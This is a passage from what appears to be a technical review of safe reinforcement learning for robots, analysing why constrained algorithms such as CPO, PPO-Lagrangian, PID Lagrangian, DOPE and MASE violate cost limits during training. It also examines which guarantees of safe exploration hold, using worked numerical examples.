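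The reference values are precise because an average over 1,000 episodes has about a seventh of the standard error of an average over the 20 in one of PPO-Lagrangian's batches. However, 1,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps can take a million steps, a tenth of the ten million that Gao and colleagues used for a whole training run. This is practical in a simulator, but a physical robot would actually commit all the violations in those extra episodes.

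The measurement shows that the critics underestimated cost, but not why. The noisy minimum may not be the cause, because neither CPO nor PID Lagrangian takes a minimum over actions in its targets. A critic whose initial estimates are near zero would also underestimate cost at first, as would one that lags behind a policy whose cost is rising, which happens when a robot learns to move faster.

It is also unclear how much the underestimation contributed to the violations. CPO and PID Lagrangian compare the limit with costs measured in recorded episodes, and use the critic only to judge which actions are better or worse than average. Underestimating every action's cost by the same amount barely affects that judgement. Underestimating dangerous actions more than safe ones could affect it, but the overall gap between estimated and true cost does not show whether this happened.

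One of Gao and colleagues' experiments fits this reading. Their method, MICE, raises the estimated cost near states that the agent remembers as unsafe, and it reduced violations. When they added a constant instead, the agent earned less reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. If the only problem were that the cost estimates were too low overall, the larger constant should have reduced violations more.

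### Updates that go too far

Suppose now that every cost estimate is exact. A policy update can still produce a violation, because the estimates describe the old policy. The change in discounted cost from an old policy π to a new policy π′ is exactly

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

where the average runs over the actions of the new policy and the states that the new policy visits. The batch contains the states that the old policy visited. A small change in steering can take the robot to a part of the floor with other hazards, where the old policy seldom went.

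CPO is the best-known attempt to control this error. It averages over the states the old policy visits instead of those the new policy would visit. At each update, it searches for the policy with the highest estimated reward whose predicted cost is at most d and whose average KL divergence from the old policy is at most δ. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, so the second limit keeps the new policy close to the old one. The policies within δ form the trust region. If none of them appears to meet the cost limit, CPO takes a recovery step that ignores reward and lowers cost.

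Achiam and colleagues proved a worst-case bound for the policy after an update:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. Using the old policy's states instead of the new policy's causes an error of at most 2γε/(1 − γ)² times the total variation distance between the policies. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities, averaged over states. If the KL divergence is δ, the distance is at most √(δ/2), and substituting this limit gives the second term of the bound.

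With the common settings δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, and with ε = 0.1, the second term is about 140. But if the cost per step is at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 1/(1 − γ), or 100, so the bound rules out no policy even when all the estimates are exact.

An ε of 0.1 is also optimistic. In the state where driving on and turning away have cost advantages of +3.9 and −3.9, raising the probability of driving on from 0.5 to 0.6 gives the new policy an average advantage of 0.78. With ε = 0.78, the bound allows an excess of about 1,090. Even with ε = 0.1, δ would have to be about 3,100 times smaller to limit the excess to 2.5, the robot's whole discounted budget. The excess is this large mostly because the horizon is long. At γ = 0.9, with the original δ and ε = 0.1, the bound allows an excess of 1.3, and the largest possible cost is 10.

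Achiam and colleagues derived a stricter update that would keep every policy within the cost limit, but noted that its steps would be too small in practice when γ is close to 1. CPO approximates this update and takes larger steps, which can break the limit. It can also take a bad step because it works from sampled estimates, and the final check on each update uses the same batch that produced the update.

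Policies don't necessarily exceed the cost limit when the bound is too loose to rule out any violation. On the circle task and a task where the agent collects apples and avoids bombs, CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and kept it there. Most of these tests used an inflated cost that also counted the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state. Without this margin, CPO still nearly satisfied the constraint.

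CPO has done worse on tasks where the hazards move between episodes. *Saute RL* (2022) compared several algorithms on a goal task with the Car robot, using data collected during training. CPO's average cost was 16.75, not far below the 19.88 of an unconstrained agent, and a tenth of its episodes had a cost of 53 or more. The comparison does not show whether these high costs came from overly large steps or wrong advantage estimates. CPO computes its advantages from a cost critic, which Gao and colleagues found to be inaccurate.

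### A multiplier that reacts late

Stooke and colleagues recognised that PPO-Lagrangian updates λ by integral control, a standard engineering method in which the response depends on the sum of past errors. Such a controller acts late because enough violations must accumulate before it responds.

A small model shows the size of the effect. Let e be the cost per episode above the limit. Suppose that reward learning raises the cost by 5 per epoch, that each unit of λ lowers it by 5 per epoch, and that λ starts at zero and grows by 0.002e per epoch. A value of λ = 1 would hold the cost steady. If the cost reaches the limit at t = 0, and we treat the epochs as continuous time, then

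e(t) = 50 sin(t/10) and λ(t) = 1 − cos(t/10).

The cost rises for 16 epochs to a peak of 75 per episode, three times the limit of 25, and returns to the limit only at epoch 31. By then λ is 2, twice the value needed, so the cost keeps falling and the agent gives up reward for no gain in safety. With 20 episodes per epoch, the robot spends about 20,000 more steps in hazards over those 31 epochs than the limit allows. The model contains no estimation error, so a better critic would not help.

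In this model, the multiplier lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Stooke and colleagues found the same pattern in real training runs, and saw oscillations or slow overshoot in most of the Safety Gym environments they tested. The lag also depends on the units of reward. When they multiplied all rewards by ten, the required λ was ten times higher, and training behaved as if the multiplier's settings were ten times smaller.

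Achiam and colleagues' experiment with the four-legged robot is the clearest evidence that this lag causes violations. They gave the Lagrangian method the same kind of trust-region update as CPO, so the two differed mainly in how they set the multiplier. CPO computes it from scratch at every update, whereas the Lagrangian method adjusts the old value. When the robot learned to run, the required multiplier rose faster than the Lagrangian method could follow, and its cost spiked.

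On tasks with a simpler robot, starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the cost within the limit but substantially reduced reward, in line with Ji and colleagues' warning. Achiam and colleagues add that the multiplier may have fallen again by the time the agent discovers a new and dangerous skill.

### PID control

Stooke and colleagues replaced the integral rule with proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which is common in industrial machinery:

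λ = max(0, K_P (J_C − d) + K_I I + K_D max(0, J_C − J_C,prev)).

I is the running sum of past excesses, which the program does not let fall below zero, and J_C,prev is the cost measured at the previous update. The proportional term, with weight K_P, responds immediately to the present excess. The derivative term, with weight K_D, responds when the cost is rising, even if it is still below the limit. With K_P and K_D at zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary multiplier.

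In the model above, adding a proportional term with K_P = 0.04 changes the excess to e(t) = 5t e^(−t/10). The excess now peaks at 18 instead of 50. The peak comes after ten epochs, and the cost then returns to the limit without going below it. The number of excess unsafe steps falls by half, to about 10,000. Violations still occur because the proportional term is zero until the cost passes the limit.

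Stooke and colleagues totaled the excess cost over all of training on four Safety Gym tasks. The proportional term lowered this total over a wide range of K_I. Raising K_I alone also removed the oscillations, but at high values λ swung between extremes and the agent earned less reward. In a test with a four-legged robot, the derivative term eliminated the overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit.

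A faster response also makes λ more sensitive to noise. If the average cost of a 20-episode batch has a standard error of 9, the proportional term in the model shifts λ by about 0.36 from one batch to the next, when the λ needed is 1. Stooke and colleagues therefore smoothed the proportional and derivative terms, which brings back part of the delay. They compute λ only from measured episode costs, so errors in the critic do not affect it directly.

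Errors in the cost estimate can lead to violations indirectly. *SCPO* (Mhamed and Gu, 2023) argues that inaccurate predictions of unsafe behaviour destabilise the learning of the multiplier λ. A poor critic might, for example, penalise the wrong actions, so that the cost stays high and λ keeps rising. When the critic improves, the penalty would then be much larger than necessary.

PID control has not helped consistently. *Saute RL* reports no significant difference between PID Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, a Lagrangian method with a trust region, even after considerable tuning. On the Car goal task, PID Lagrangian had the lower average cost during training, at 13.72 against 16.65, but the costliest 1 per cent of its episodes cost 83 or more, compared with 64 for TRPO-Lagrangian. It is therefore arguably not an improvement when the concern is rare, severe failures.

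In *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that a Lagrangian method applies no penalty while the policy approaches the limit from below. This is true while the multiplier is zero, but a multiplier that rose after an earlier violation can stay positive for a while. They propose a barrier penalty that starts before the limit. According to one of their theoretical results, the barrier method's advantage over the Lagrangian method in cumulative violations grows without bound as training continues. Since cumulative violations cannot be negative, this is possible only if the Lagrangian method never stops violating the constraint. Their guarantee for each update also contains the factor √(2δ)γ/(1 − γ)², so it is as weak as CPO's over long horizons.

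### Training without a critic

Removing the critic is one way to find out how much trouble it causes. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) presents an algorithm for tasks that allow no violations, and its main version has neither a critic nor a Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm evaluates each action by adding up the discounted rewards and costs that the agent recorded afterwards. At each update, it computes the step that would lower cost most within a trust region and the step that would raise reward most. It then mixes the two so that the predicted fall in cost is at least a fraction β (0.75 by default) of the largest possible fall.

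Wagner and colleagues also tested a version that estimates advantages with a learned critic. The table gives the percentage of episodes without a violation at the end of training, averaged over five seeds. The goal and circle tasks use the hardest level of Safety-Gymnasium.

| Task | No critic, β = 0.75 | With critic, β = 0.75 | With critic, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car robot, goal | 66 ± 8 | 40 ± 7 | 62 ± 7 |
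| Point robot, goal | 68 ± 7 | 51 ± 9 | 69 ± 10 |
| Car robot, circle | 99 ± 1 | 96 ± 7 | 99 ± 2 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 98 ± 2 | 100 ± 0 | 98 ± 3 |

At the same β, the version with a critic was less safe on three of the four tasks. The gap was large on both goal tasks but smaller than the spread between seeds on the circle task. A small increase in β almost closed the gap on the goal tasks, so the agent could still be nearly as safe with a critic as without one.

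On the goal tasks, about a third of the critic-free version's episodes still contained a violation after 20 million steps, and with the Car robot the average cost was 18 per episode. Errors in a learned critic cannot explain these violations, because this version had no critic. Wagner and colleagues attribute them partly to sparse cost signals and to noisy gradients estimated from limited samples. On the goal task, a robot that narrowly misses a hazard records the same zero cost as one that stays well away.

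In theory, with exact updates and a finite number of states, the algorithm's cost never rises from one policy to the next. But on the circle task, policies that had reached almost zero cost sometimes became unsafe again for a while. The algorithm uses no critic or multiplier, which leaves the update and the sampled data behind it as possible causes. Wagner and colleagues point to the update rule, which ignores how close a safe policy is to becoming unsafe. They also found that the algorithm's simplified formula accurately predicted changes in estimated cost. However, they checked this on the same samples that produced the update, so the result does not show how well the formula predicts changes for the next batch.

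However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the cost critic, because the version with a critic also estimates rewards differently. On the Car goal task, its reward from violation-free episodes was 5.9, compared with 1.4 without a critic, so it may have been less safe partly because it pursued the goal more effectively. The version without a critic relies on recorded costs, which avoid the bias from bootstrapping but are noisier than a critic's estimates.

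Another limitation is that Wagner and colleagues measured safety after 1,000 epochs, when a critic has had far more data than in the first ten, and left safety during training outside the scope of their work. A critic that has little effect on safety at the end of training could still cause many violations at the start.

Separating the causes would require an experiment in the first few epochs. A researcher could replace the critic's advantages with values measured in many extra simulated episodes, as Gao and colleagues did to obtain their true costs, while keeping the multiplier and step size fixed. Repeating the runs with a different multiplier, and then with a smaller step, would show how much each cause contributes. Every run would start with the same untrained policy, so the violations in the first batch would be the same.

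## What can be guaranteed before any data is collected

No algorithm can guarantee that a robot will collect its first batch of data safely unless the designer knows something about the task in advance. This is true whether or not the algorithm uses a neural network.

### Two environments and no data

Suppose the robot starts each episode at a fork and has to take the left or the right passage. In environment A, the left passage leads to 60 unsafe steps and the right passage to none. In environment B, the numbers are swapped. Everything else is the same, and the limit d is 25.

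The agent has no data before the first episode, so its first policy must be the same in A and B. Let p be the probability that this policy goes left. Its expected cost is 60p in A and 60(1 − p) in B. These add up to 60, so at least one is 30 or more. Every algorithm therefore breaks the constraint in one of the two environments in the first episode. One trip is enough to tell the environments apart, but by then the agent has already run the unsafe policy.

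A robot can sometimes meet a limit on expected cost by choosing a passage at random. If the unsafe passage had a cost of 40 instead of 60, a robot that tossed a coin would have an expected cost of 20 in both environments, which is within the limit. With two passages, the argument therefore works only if the harm is more than twice the limit. If the robot must never enter a hazard, the argument works for any harm, because the probabilities of choosing the two passages, p and 1 − p, cannot both be zero.

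In *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) also conclude that an agent that starts with no information about its environment cannot ensure with high probability that it will never violate a safety constraint.

### Knowledge that makes safe exploration possible

The argument fails if the designer knows a third passage with an expected cost of 10, because the robot can take it in the first episode and satisfy the constraint in both environments. Taking this passage is a baseline policy, and most of the theory assumes that one is available. A baseline policy can be slow or clumsy as long as it is safe. Huang and colleagues point out that many engineering systems already have one, such as a rule-based controller that has run safely for years.

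Knowing how smooth the cost function is also helps. Suppose the robot chooses a steering angle, and the designer knows that the expected cost changes by at most 2 per degree. If one angle has an expected cost of 10, every angle within 7.5 degrees of it has an expected cost of at most 25. Trying an angle near the edge of this range may extend it, but the robot still needs one safe angle to start from. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, note that if an unknown cost function has no regularity, an agent cannot infer whether its decisions are safe.

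A warning also helps if it comes early enough for the robot to avoid the harm. If the robot can see a hazard from the entrance of a passage and turn back unharmed, it can safely try either passage. The designer then needs a way for the robot to stop safely at any moment, rather than a policy that is safe for a whole episode.

### Pessimism with two routes

An agent that only follows the baseline policy learns only about that policy. To find a better one, it has to depart from the baseline without exceeding the limit. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2021) shows how to do this when there are few enough states and actions for the agent to count its visits to each state-action pair.

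Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1. After N visits to a state and action, the true average cost is within √(Z/N) of the measured average, where

Z = ln(16 S² A H K / δ).

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the episode length, K is the number of episodes, and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. Pessimism means acting on the upper end of this interval.

Suppose the robot chooses between two routes at the start of each episode. The designer knows that the old route's average cost is 10. The new route's cost is between 0 and 100 per episode, and its true average is 20, but the robot does not know this average. The limit is 25. With one state, one decision per episode, K = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, Z is 15.7. After N trips on the new route, the upper bound U on its average cost is the smaller of 100 and the measured average plus 396/√N.

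The robot may take the new route with any probability p that satisfies

pU + 10(1 − p) ≤ 25, which means p ≤ 15 / (U − 10).

If the measured average is always 20, the permitted probability rises like this:

| Trips on the new route | Upper bound U | Largest permitted p | True expected cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.17 | 11.7 |
| 100 | 59.6 | 0.30 | 13.0 |
| 400 | 39.8 | 0.50 | 15.0 |
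| 1,000 | 32.5 | 0.67 | 16.7 |
| 2,500 | 27.9 | 0.84 | 18.4 |
| 6,269 | 25.0 | 1.00 | 20.0 |

The robot needs about 8,200 episodes to reach the last row. If the new route's true cost is 60, p never rises above 0.3, where the expected cost is exactly 25. The robot can therefore learn that a route is unsafe without breaking the constraint.

A robot that had to prove the new route safe before its first trip would never take it, because U starts at 100 and only trips can lower it. Exploration is possible here because the old route costs 15 less than the limit and the new one cannot cost more than 100. If the new route could cost a million, p would start at 0.000015, and if its cost had no bound, p would stay at zero. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) identifies these two assumptions, a baseline with a known safety margin and a bounded violation at each step, as the basis of most zero-violation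 results. The assumptions exclude the most serious accidents, such as a robot destroying itself, which a budget on expected cost describes poorly.

OptPess-LP, Liu and colleagues' algorithm, applies the same idea to problems with many states. The agent must now also estimate where each action leads, and errors in those estimates add up over an episode, so the algorithm increases the cost of each state and action by (1 + HS) times the radius √(Z/N). It then computes a pessimistic total cost for each policy. At first it runs only the baseline. Once the baseline's pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit, the algorithm permits every policy whose pessimistic cost is at most d. It picks the permitted policy with the highest optimistic reward, which encourages the agent to visit states it has seldom seen. The permitted set widens as the counts grow.

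This procedure is much more cautious than the calculation for the two routes. It estimates the baseline's cost from data even though the designer has supplied the true figure. In the example, the upper bound on the baseline's cost would have to fall below 17.5, which takes about 2,800 episodes with the plain radius. With the factor (1 + HS), which is 2 here, it takes about 11,100, more than the 10,000 episodes planned.

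### Violations that cancel and violations that do not

Theorems about safe exploration count violations in different ways. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes soft violation, which adds up the differences between each episode's expected cost and the limit, from hard violation, which adds up only the excesses. Suppose the limit is 25 and a robot alternates between policies with expected costs of 0 and 50. Over each pair of episodes, its soft violation is zero because the safe episode cancels the unsafe one, but its hard violation grows by 25. A bound on soft violation permits the oscillations of PPO-Lagrangian, so it is of little use to someone training on a physical machine.

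Even zero hard violation means only that every policy the agent runs has an expected cost within the limit. A single episode can still have a far higher cost, such as 100 for a trip on the new route.

In this theory, the agent gives up reward to stay safe, and regret is the total it gives up over K episodes compared with the best safe policy. If regret is proportional to √K, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero as K grows. The table follows Yu and colleagues' comparison and leaves out constants and logarithms. The margin m is the limit minus the baseline's expected cost.

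| Algorithm | Bound on regret | Hard violation |
|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP (optimistic, no baseline) | H² S √(AK) | H² S √(AK) |
| OptPess-LP | H³ √(S³AK) / m | 0 |
| DOPE | H³ S √(AK) / m | 0 |
| DOPE+ | H^2.5 S √(AK) / m | 0 |

The guarantees of zero violations hold with high probability. Even without a constraint, no algorithm can have regret that grows more slowly than H^1.5 √(SAK). The regret bound for DOPE+, Yu and colleagues' algorithm, is larger by a factor of √S × H/m, so it grows as the baseline gets closer to the limit. With a margin m of 15 and episodes of H = 1,000 steps, H/m is about 67.

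Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, set out to fix a practical fault in OptPess-LP. When they implemented it, its pessimism discouraged exploration so strongly that it ran the baseline for long stretches. DOPE keeps the pessimistic cost and the reward bonus but adds a second form of optimism. It considers every model of the environment that is consistent with the data, and plans with whichever promises the most reward. The chosen policy could then be unsafe in the true environment, because the algorithm judged it in a flattering one. The cost penalty is large enough to cover this difference:

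true cost ≤ cost in the chosen model + largest possible error ≤ pessimistic cost ≤ d.

In the first episodes, the penalties can be too large for any policy to satisfy the penalized constraint, so DOPE runs the baseline policy for a number of episodes proportional to S²AH⁴/m². Halving the margin m quadruples that number.

Bura and colleagues tested the algorithms on two very small problems. One has three states and six steps per episode. In the other, which has 21 states, a wireless station chooses between a fast and a slow service for streaming media, and the constraint limits use of the fast one. The baseline policies used a fifth of what the constraints allowed. Over 20 runs, OptCMDP violated the constraints heavily, while OptPess-LP and DOPE never did. DOPE stopped using the baseline policy much sooner than OptPess-LP and had lower regret. Still, even without its hidden factors, the formula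 for the length of the baseline period gives about 4,000 episodes for the three-state problem and 550,000 for the streaming problem.

DOPE+ reduces the penalty by using a tighter bound on the effect of prediction errors. DOPE's penalty is set as if an error in predicting the next state could change the future cost by as much as H at every step. Yu and colleagues showed that the variance of these future costs, added up over an episode, is at most 2H² instead of H³. This removes a factor of √H from the regret and a factor of H from the baseline period. They also found a small flaw in DOPE's proof, which requires penalties that never grow as data arrive, and supplied a penalty with this property.

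In the DOPE+ experiment, with three states, 30 steps per episode and 200,000 episodes, DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE, and neither violated the constraint. However, the penalty in the DOPE+ theorem contains a term of at least 10,000H²S²/N, multiplied by a squared logarithm. In this experiment, that term would exceed 400 per step even after 200,000 visits, before multiplying by the logarithm, although the total cost of an episode is at most 30. No policy would ever have passed with that penalty, so the experiment presumably used smaller constants. The absence of violations is encouraging, but it does not test the theorem's guarantee.

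*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends these results to linear problems, where known features of states and actions replace the table. It obtains zero violation in every episode and needs the baseline in only a logarithmic number of them. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) mixes each exploratory policy with the baseline to keep the pessimistic cost within the limits, much as the robot does with its two routes. While it does this, its algorithm also searches for a better baseline.

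Designers without a baseline have to accept some violations. Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, requires only that a safe policy exists and that its cost is known. It tightens the limit by an amount that shrinks over time, and its total violation stays below a constant however long training lasts. But cautious episodes later in training can cancel early violations in this total. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee that is clearer for an engineer, because violations can occur only during an initial estimation phase and every later policy is safe. The bound on the length of that phase grows with H⁴S²A. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) applies a limit at each step, so staying under it at one step cannot offset an excess at another. It assumes only that some unknown safe policy exists, and it bounds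 the total excess but does not eliminate it.

### Exploring without a reward

Huang and colleagues ask whether an agent can explore safely before anyone has decided what it should do. In their framework, SWEET, the agent knows the cost function and a baseline but receives no reward while it explores. A person then specifies any reward and constraint, and the agent must compute a nearly optimal safe policy from the data it has already collected.

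SWEET uses a function U(π) that bounds the error in the predicted value of a policy π. The agent permits only the baseline until the baseline's predicted cost plus U is clearly below the limit. It then permits every policy it can prove safe by the same kind of test, with a small allowance for any random actions the agent adds. Of these, it runs the policy with the largest U, where its predictions are least certain. It stops when U is small for every permitted policy.

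The best policy for the new reward may be one that the agent was never allowed to run, so the agent also needs accurate predictions outside the permitted set. Mixing solves this problem again. For any forbidden policy π, the agent can follow π with probability q and the baseline otherwise. If q is small enough, this mixture is permitted, so its U is below the stopping threshold T. Huang and colleagues construct U to be concave, so the mixture's U is at least q times U(π), and therefore U(π) ≤ T/q. If q is 0.1, the error for the forbidden policy is at most ten times the threshold.

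When the later task has no constraint, the number of episodes SWEET needs is at most of the order of

(HS²A / Δ²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²).

Here ε is the accepted loss of reward, κ is the baseline's margin, and Δ is the gap between the limit and the lowest achievable cost. Huang and colleagues scale costs so that an episode's total is at most 1. Their title claims that safety requires almost no additional data, because the best known figure without any constraint is HS²A/ε², but this comparison treats Δ as a constant. The robot's limit of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 is 0.025 on this scale, so Δ is at most 0.025 and 1/Δ² is at least 1,600.

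### Stopping before harm

Wachi and colleagues want a stricter form of safety, with no violations at any step. Their method, MASE, assumes an emergency stop that returns the agent to its starting state from any state. It also assumes an uncertainty estimate Γ(s, a) such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true cost is within Γ of the predicted cost μ for every state and action.

At each step, the agent may choose only actions for which μ + Γ is at most the current threshold. If the next state offers no such action, the agent stops the episode and receives a penalty for the action that led there. The penalty is inversely proportional to the smallest Γ in that state, so it is small early in training, when Γ is large and many stops are unnecessary. As Γ shrinks, the program updates the penalties in its stored data. The safety guarantee follows directly from the assumption about Γ, but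 Wachi and colleagues say that finding a valid Γ is highly challenging in general. They provide one for costs that depend on known features through a simple formula, and another for costs that fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes a certain smoothness.

They tested the second version on Safety Gym's goal task with the Point and Car robots, with a limit of 20 per episode. MASE kept every training episode within the limit, while CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded it repeatedly, especially early on. MASE's final reward was lower than theirs.

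This is a striking result for training on 0-or-1 costs, but it barely tests the uncertainty estimate. MASE uses the remaining budget for the episode as the threshold for each step. No single step costs more than 1, so every action passes until less than 1 remains. The agent may thus drive through hazards for most of its budget before the emergency stop ends the episode. Even if Γ were badly wrong, an episode could exceed the limit by only about one step's cost. The theorem does not apply to these experiments, because a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard is not smooth in the required sense, and because they used a deeper variant of the model. The experiments do show that a reliable stop is very effective. On a physical robot, however, someone has to provide that stop, and a fast vehicle cannot halt instantly.

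### Why neural critics do not inherit the guarantees

Visit counts don't help with the wheeled robot because its states almost never recur, so N stays at 0 or 1 and the intervals never shrink. Dividing each of its 72 inputs into ten ranges would create 10^72 states. Even if the task could be described with 1,000 states and nine actions, DOPE's expression for the baseline period would give 4 × 10^16 episodes with H = 1,000 and a margin of 15, and the DOPE+ expression would give 4 × 10^13. These are upper bounds, and the number actually needed may be far lower, but Ray and colleagues trained their robots for 10,000 episodes.

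Linear models and Gaussian processes don't require counting visits to each state, because the designer fixes in advance how observations in one state affect predictions in another. A neural network learns this relationship from the data, so two networks can fit the same batch equally well and disagree completely about a state outside it. Fujimoto and colleagues' two-state example demonstrates that we can't tell from the training loss which network is wrong. Pessimistic neural critics therefore add a margin whose size is justified by experiment rather than proof.

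A valid upper bound on cost would not be enough either. At every episode, OptPess-LP and DOPE use linear programming to search all policies, and they never run one whose upper bound exceeds d. If PPO-Lagrangian's critic produced a correct upper bound of 60, the algorithm would raise the penalty on some actions but still run the new policy on the robot. It would need a separate test before each batch and a baseline to run when the test fails.

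*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents an algorithm that adjusts a policy's parameters directly, which is closer to how engineers train large policies. The algorithm estimates the effect of a change by running slightly perturbed policies, and limits each update so that no constraint loses more than half of its proven safety margin. With probability at least 1 − Tδ, every policy it runs over T updates is safe, including the perturbed ones. For 95 per cent confidence over 1,000 updates, δ must be 0.00005, and a smaller δ generally requires more samples per update. The starting policy must already have a safety margin. The size of the perturbations depends on a bound on how quickly costs can change with the parameters, and a useful bound is hard to obtain for a large neural network.

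## Reduced models that need less data

The wheeled robot's states almost never recur, but counting visits can still work if the program treats many similar states as one and pools their data. This mapping from many states to a few is called a state abstraction. A small model built on it, called a reduced order model, can replace the full problem when the program predicts safety cost. Zhou and colleagues designed GenSafe, a safety filter for the first epochs of training, around such a model. Pooling gives each estimate more data, but it adds error when the merged states aren't equally dangerous.

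### More samples, coarser estimates

Suppose the program sorts states into K clusters and actions into a few groups. Costs lie between 0 and 1. Each time the robot takes an action from one group in one cluster, the program records the cost. After n records, it uses their average Ĉ as the estimate for every state s in that cluster and every action a in that group. If the records are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

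|Ĉ − C(s, a)| ≤ ε + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

Here C(s, a) is the true average cost of taking action a in state s, and ε is the largest difference in true cost between any states and actions that share the estimate. The first term is the abstraction error, which usually grows as the program merges more. The second is the sampling error, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value. It shrinks with more merging because larger clusters contain more records.

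For example, if the robot's states lie on a plane divided into K equal clusters, each cluster is 1/√K times as wide as the plane. If cost changes gradually, ε might then be about 1/√K. If the robot's steps are spread evenly across the clusters and nine groups of actions, each estimate has 20,000/(9K) records after one epoch. The table gives the bound for a single estimate at 95 per cent confidence.

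| Clusters K | Abstraction error ε | Bound after 1 epoch | Bound after 30 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 36 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.16 |

After one epoch the bound is lowest with about 35 clusters, and after 30 epochs with about 190. If the number of clusters, K, stays at 100, the bound never falls below 0.10, however long the robot trains. The calculation also assumes better sampling than the robot gets, because consecutive steps of an episode are similar and the robot visits some clusters far more often than others.

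In the hazard task, cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a circle. Suppose a cluster contains 100 equally common states, and driving forward is harmful in ten of them and harmless in the rest, so its average cost is 0.1. A filter that allows costs up to 0.05 forbids driving forward in all 100 states, and one that allows costs up to 0.2 permits it in all 100, including the ten where it does harm. More data make the estimate of the average more precise but don't separate the harmful states from the harmless ones.

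Small errors in single steps also add up when the program predicts the discounted future cost. Let e_C be the largest error in the predicted cost of a step, and e_T the largest total variation distance between the predicted and true probabilities of the next cluster. If R is the difference between the highest and lowest values in the reduced model, the error in a state's predicted future cost is at most

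(e_C + γ e_T R) / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, a cost error of 0.01 per step contributes up to 1.0, or 40% of the robot's discounted budget of 2.5. A transition error of 0.01 contributes up to 7.7 if R is 7.8, the cost of driving through the hazard in the earlier example. A reduced model can therefore predict the next few steps fairly accurately and still be useless for checking a limit on the long-run total cost.

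### Keeping only what matters for safety

The abstraction error is zero if the merged states differ only in ways that do not affect safety. The position of the goal, for example, does not change where the hazards are or how the robot moves. A program that ignores the goal can pool the data from all states that are otherwise alike without adding error to its estimates of immediate cost.

AlwaysSafe, a method published in 2021, relies on this kind of merging. The designer supplies a small model that contains only the features relevant to safety. According to *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022), a survey of methods that keep an agent safe while it runs, this model restricts the agent's exploration so that it can learn an optimal policy for the full problem without violating the constraints. This guarantee is consistent with the example of the two passages because the designer's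 model would already specify which passage is unsafe. The agent still has to learn how to earn reward, which is often the larger part of the task.

A reduced model that leaves out the goal can still predict costs and movements correctly, but not the future cost of a policy that steers towards the goal. Suppose the robot is heading for a hazard. In half of the merged states, the goal lies beyond the hazard and the robot drives on, at a discounted cost of 7.8. In the other half, the goal is elsewhere and the robot turns away, at no cost. The reduced model contains only the average behaviour, so it predicts 3.9 for all of these states and is wrong by 3.9 in each, even though its costs and movements are exact. The bound above leaves out this error because it assumes that the policy behaves the same way in all merged states.

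### Simplified physics

Engineers can also use physics to decide what to leave out of a model. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) considers systems in which one part of the state drives another, as when a flying vehicle's tilt determines the force that moves it. The reduced model lets the policy set the tilt directly. Training solves a CMDP in this model and produces a policy that is safe there.

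The policy may not be safe on the full vehicle, because the reduced model omits the time the vehicle needs to tilt. A drone that flies at 5 metres per second and takes 0.3 seconds to tilt backwards travels about 1.5 metres before it brakes properly. If the policy learned to brake one metre before a wall, the drone hits the wall. More training in the reduced model can't correct this.

Zhou, Oguz and colleagues (2020) wrote a direct predecessor to GenSafe, *Learning a Low-dimensional Representation of a Safe Region for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to keep a quadcopter within a safe region, a set of states from which a known corrective controller can bring it back to hovering. A supervisor lets the learning policy fly inside the region and hands over to the corrective controller at the boundary. The quadcopter's state has 12 dimensions, and the usual methods for computing such a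 region become impractical above about six.

An earlier version of the supervisor used a simplified physical model to estimate the region. According to Zhou, Oguz and colleagues, finding such a model usually takes a thorough understanding of the system and several rounds of testing. They replaced it with a map learned from simulation. They simulated 10,000 starting states, recorded whether the corrective controller saved the quadcopter from each one, and placed the states on a plane. States with similar recovery flights were close together, but two states were slightly further apart if only one recovery succeeded.

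The program then divided the plane into 3,600 cells and estimated the chance of recovery in each. The cells averaged 2.8 simulated starts each, but the program used a cell's starts only if there were at least three. It gave cells with fewer an initial recovery probability of 0.05, so the supervisor treated them as unsafe.

The map was tested on a second simulated quadcopter, which was lighter and had weaker motors, to imitate the difference between simulation and reality. It was updated with the results of new recovery attempts. After 200 attempts, the original simulations still mostly determined the map. Its estimates were considered reliable after 2,000 attempts. The attempts started from randomly chosen states, many of which would lead to a crash on a physical machine.

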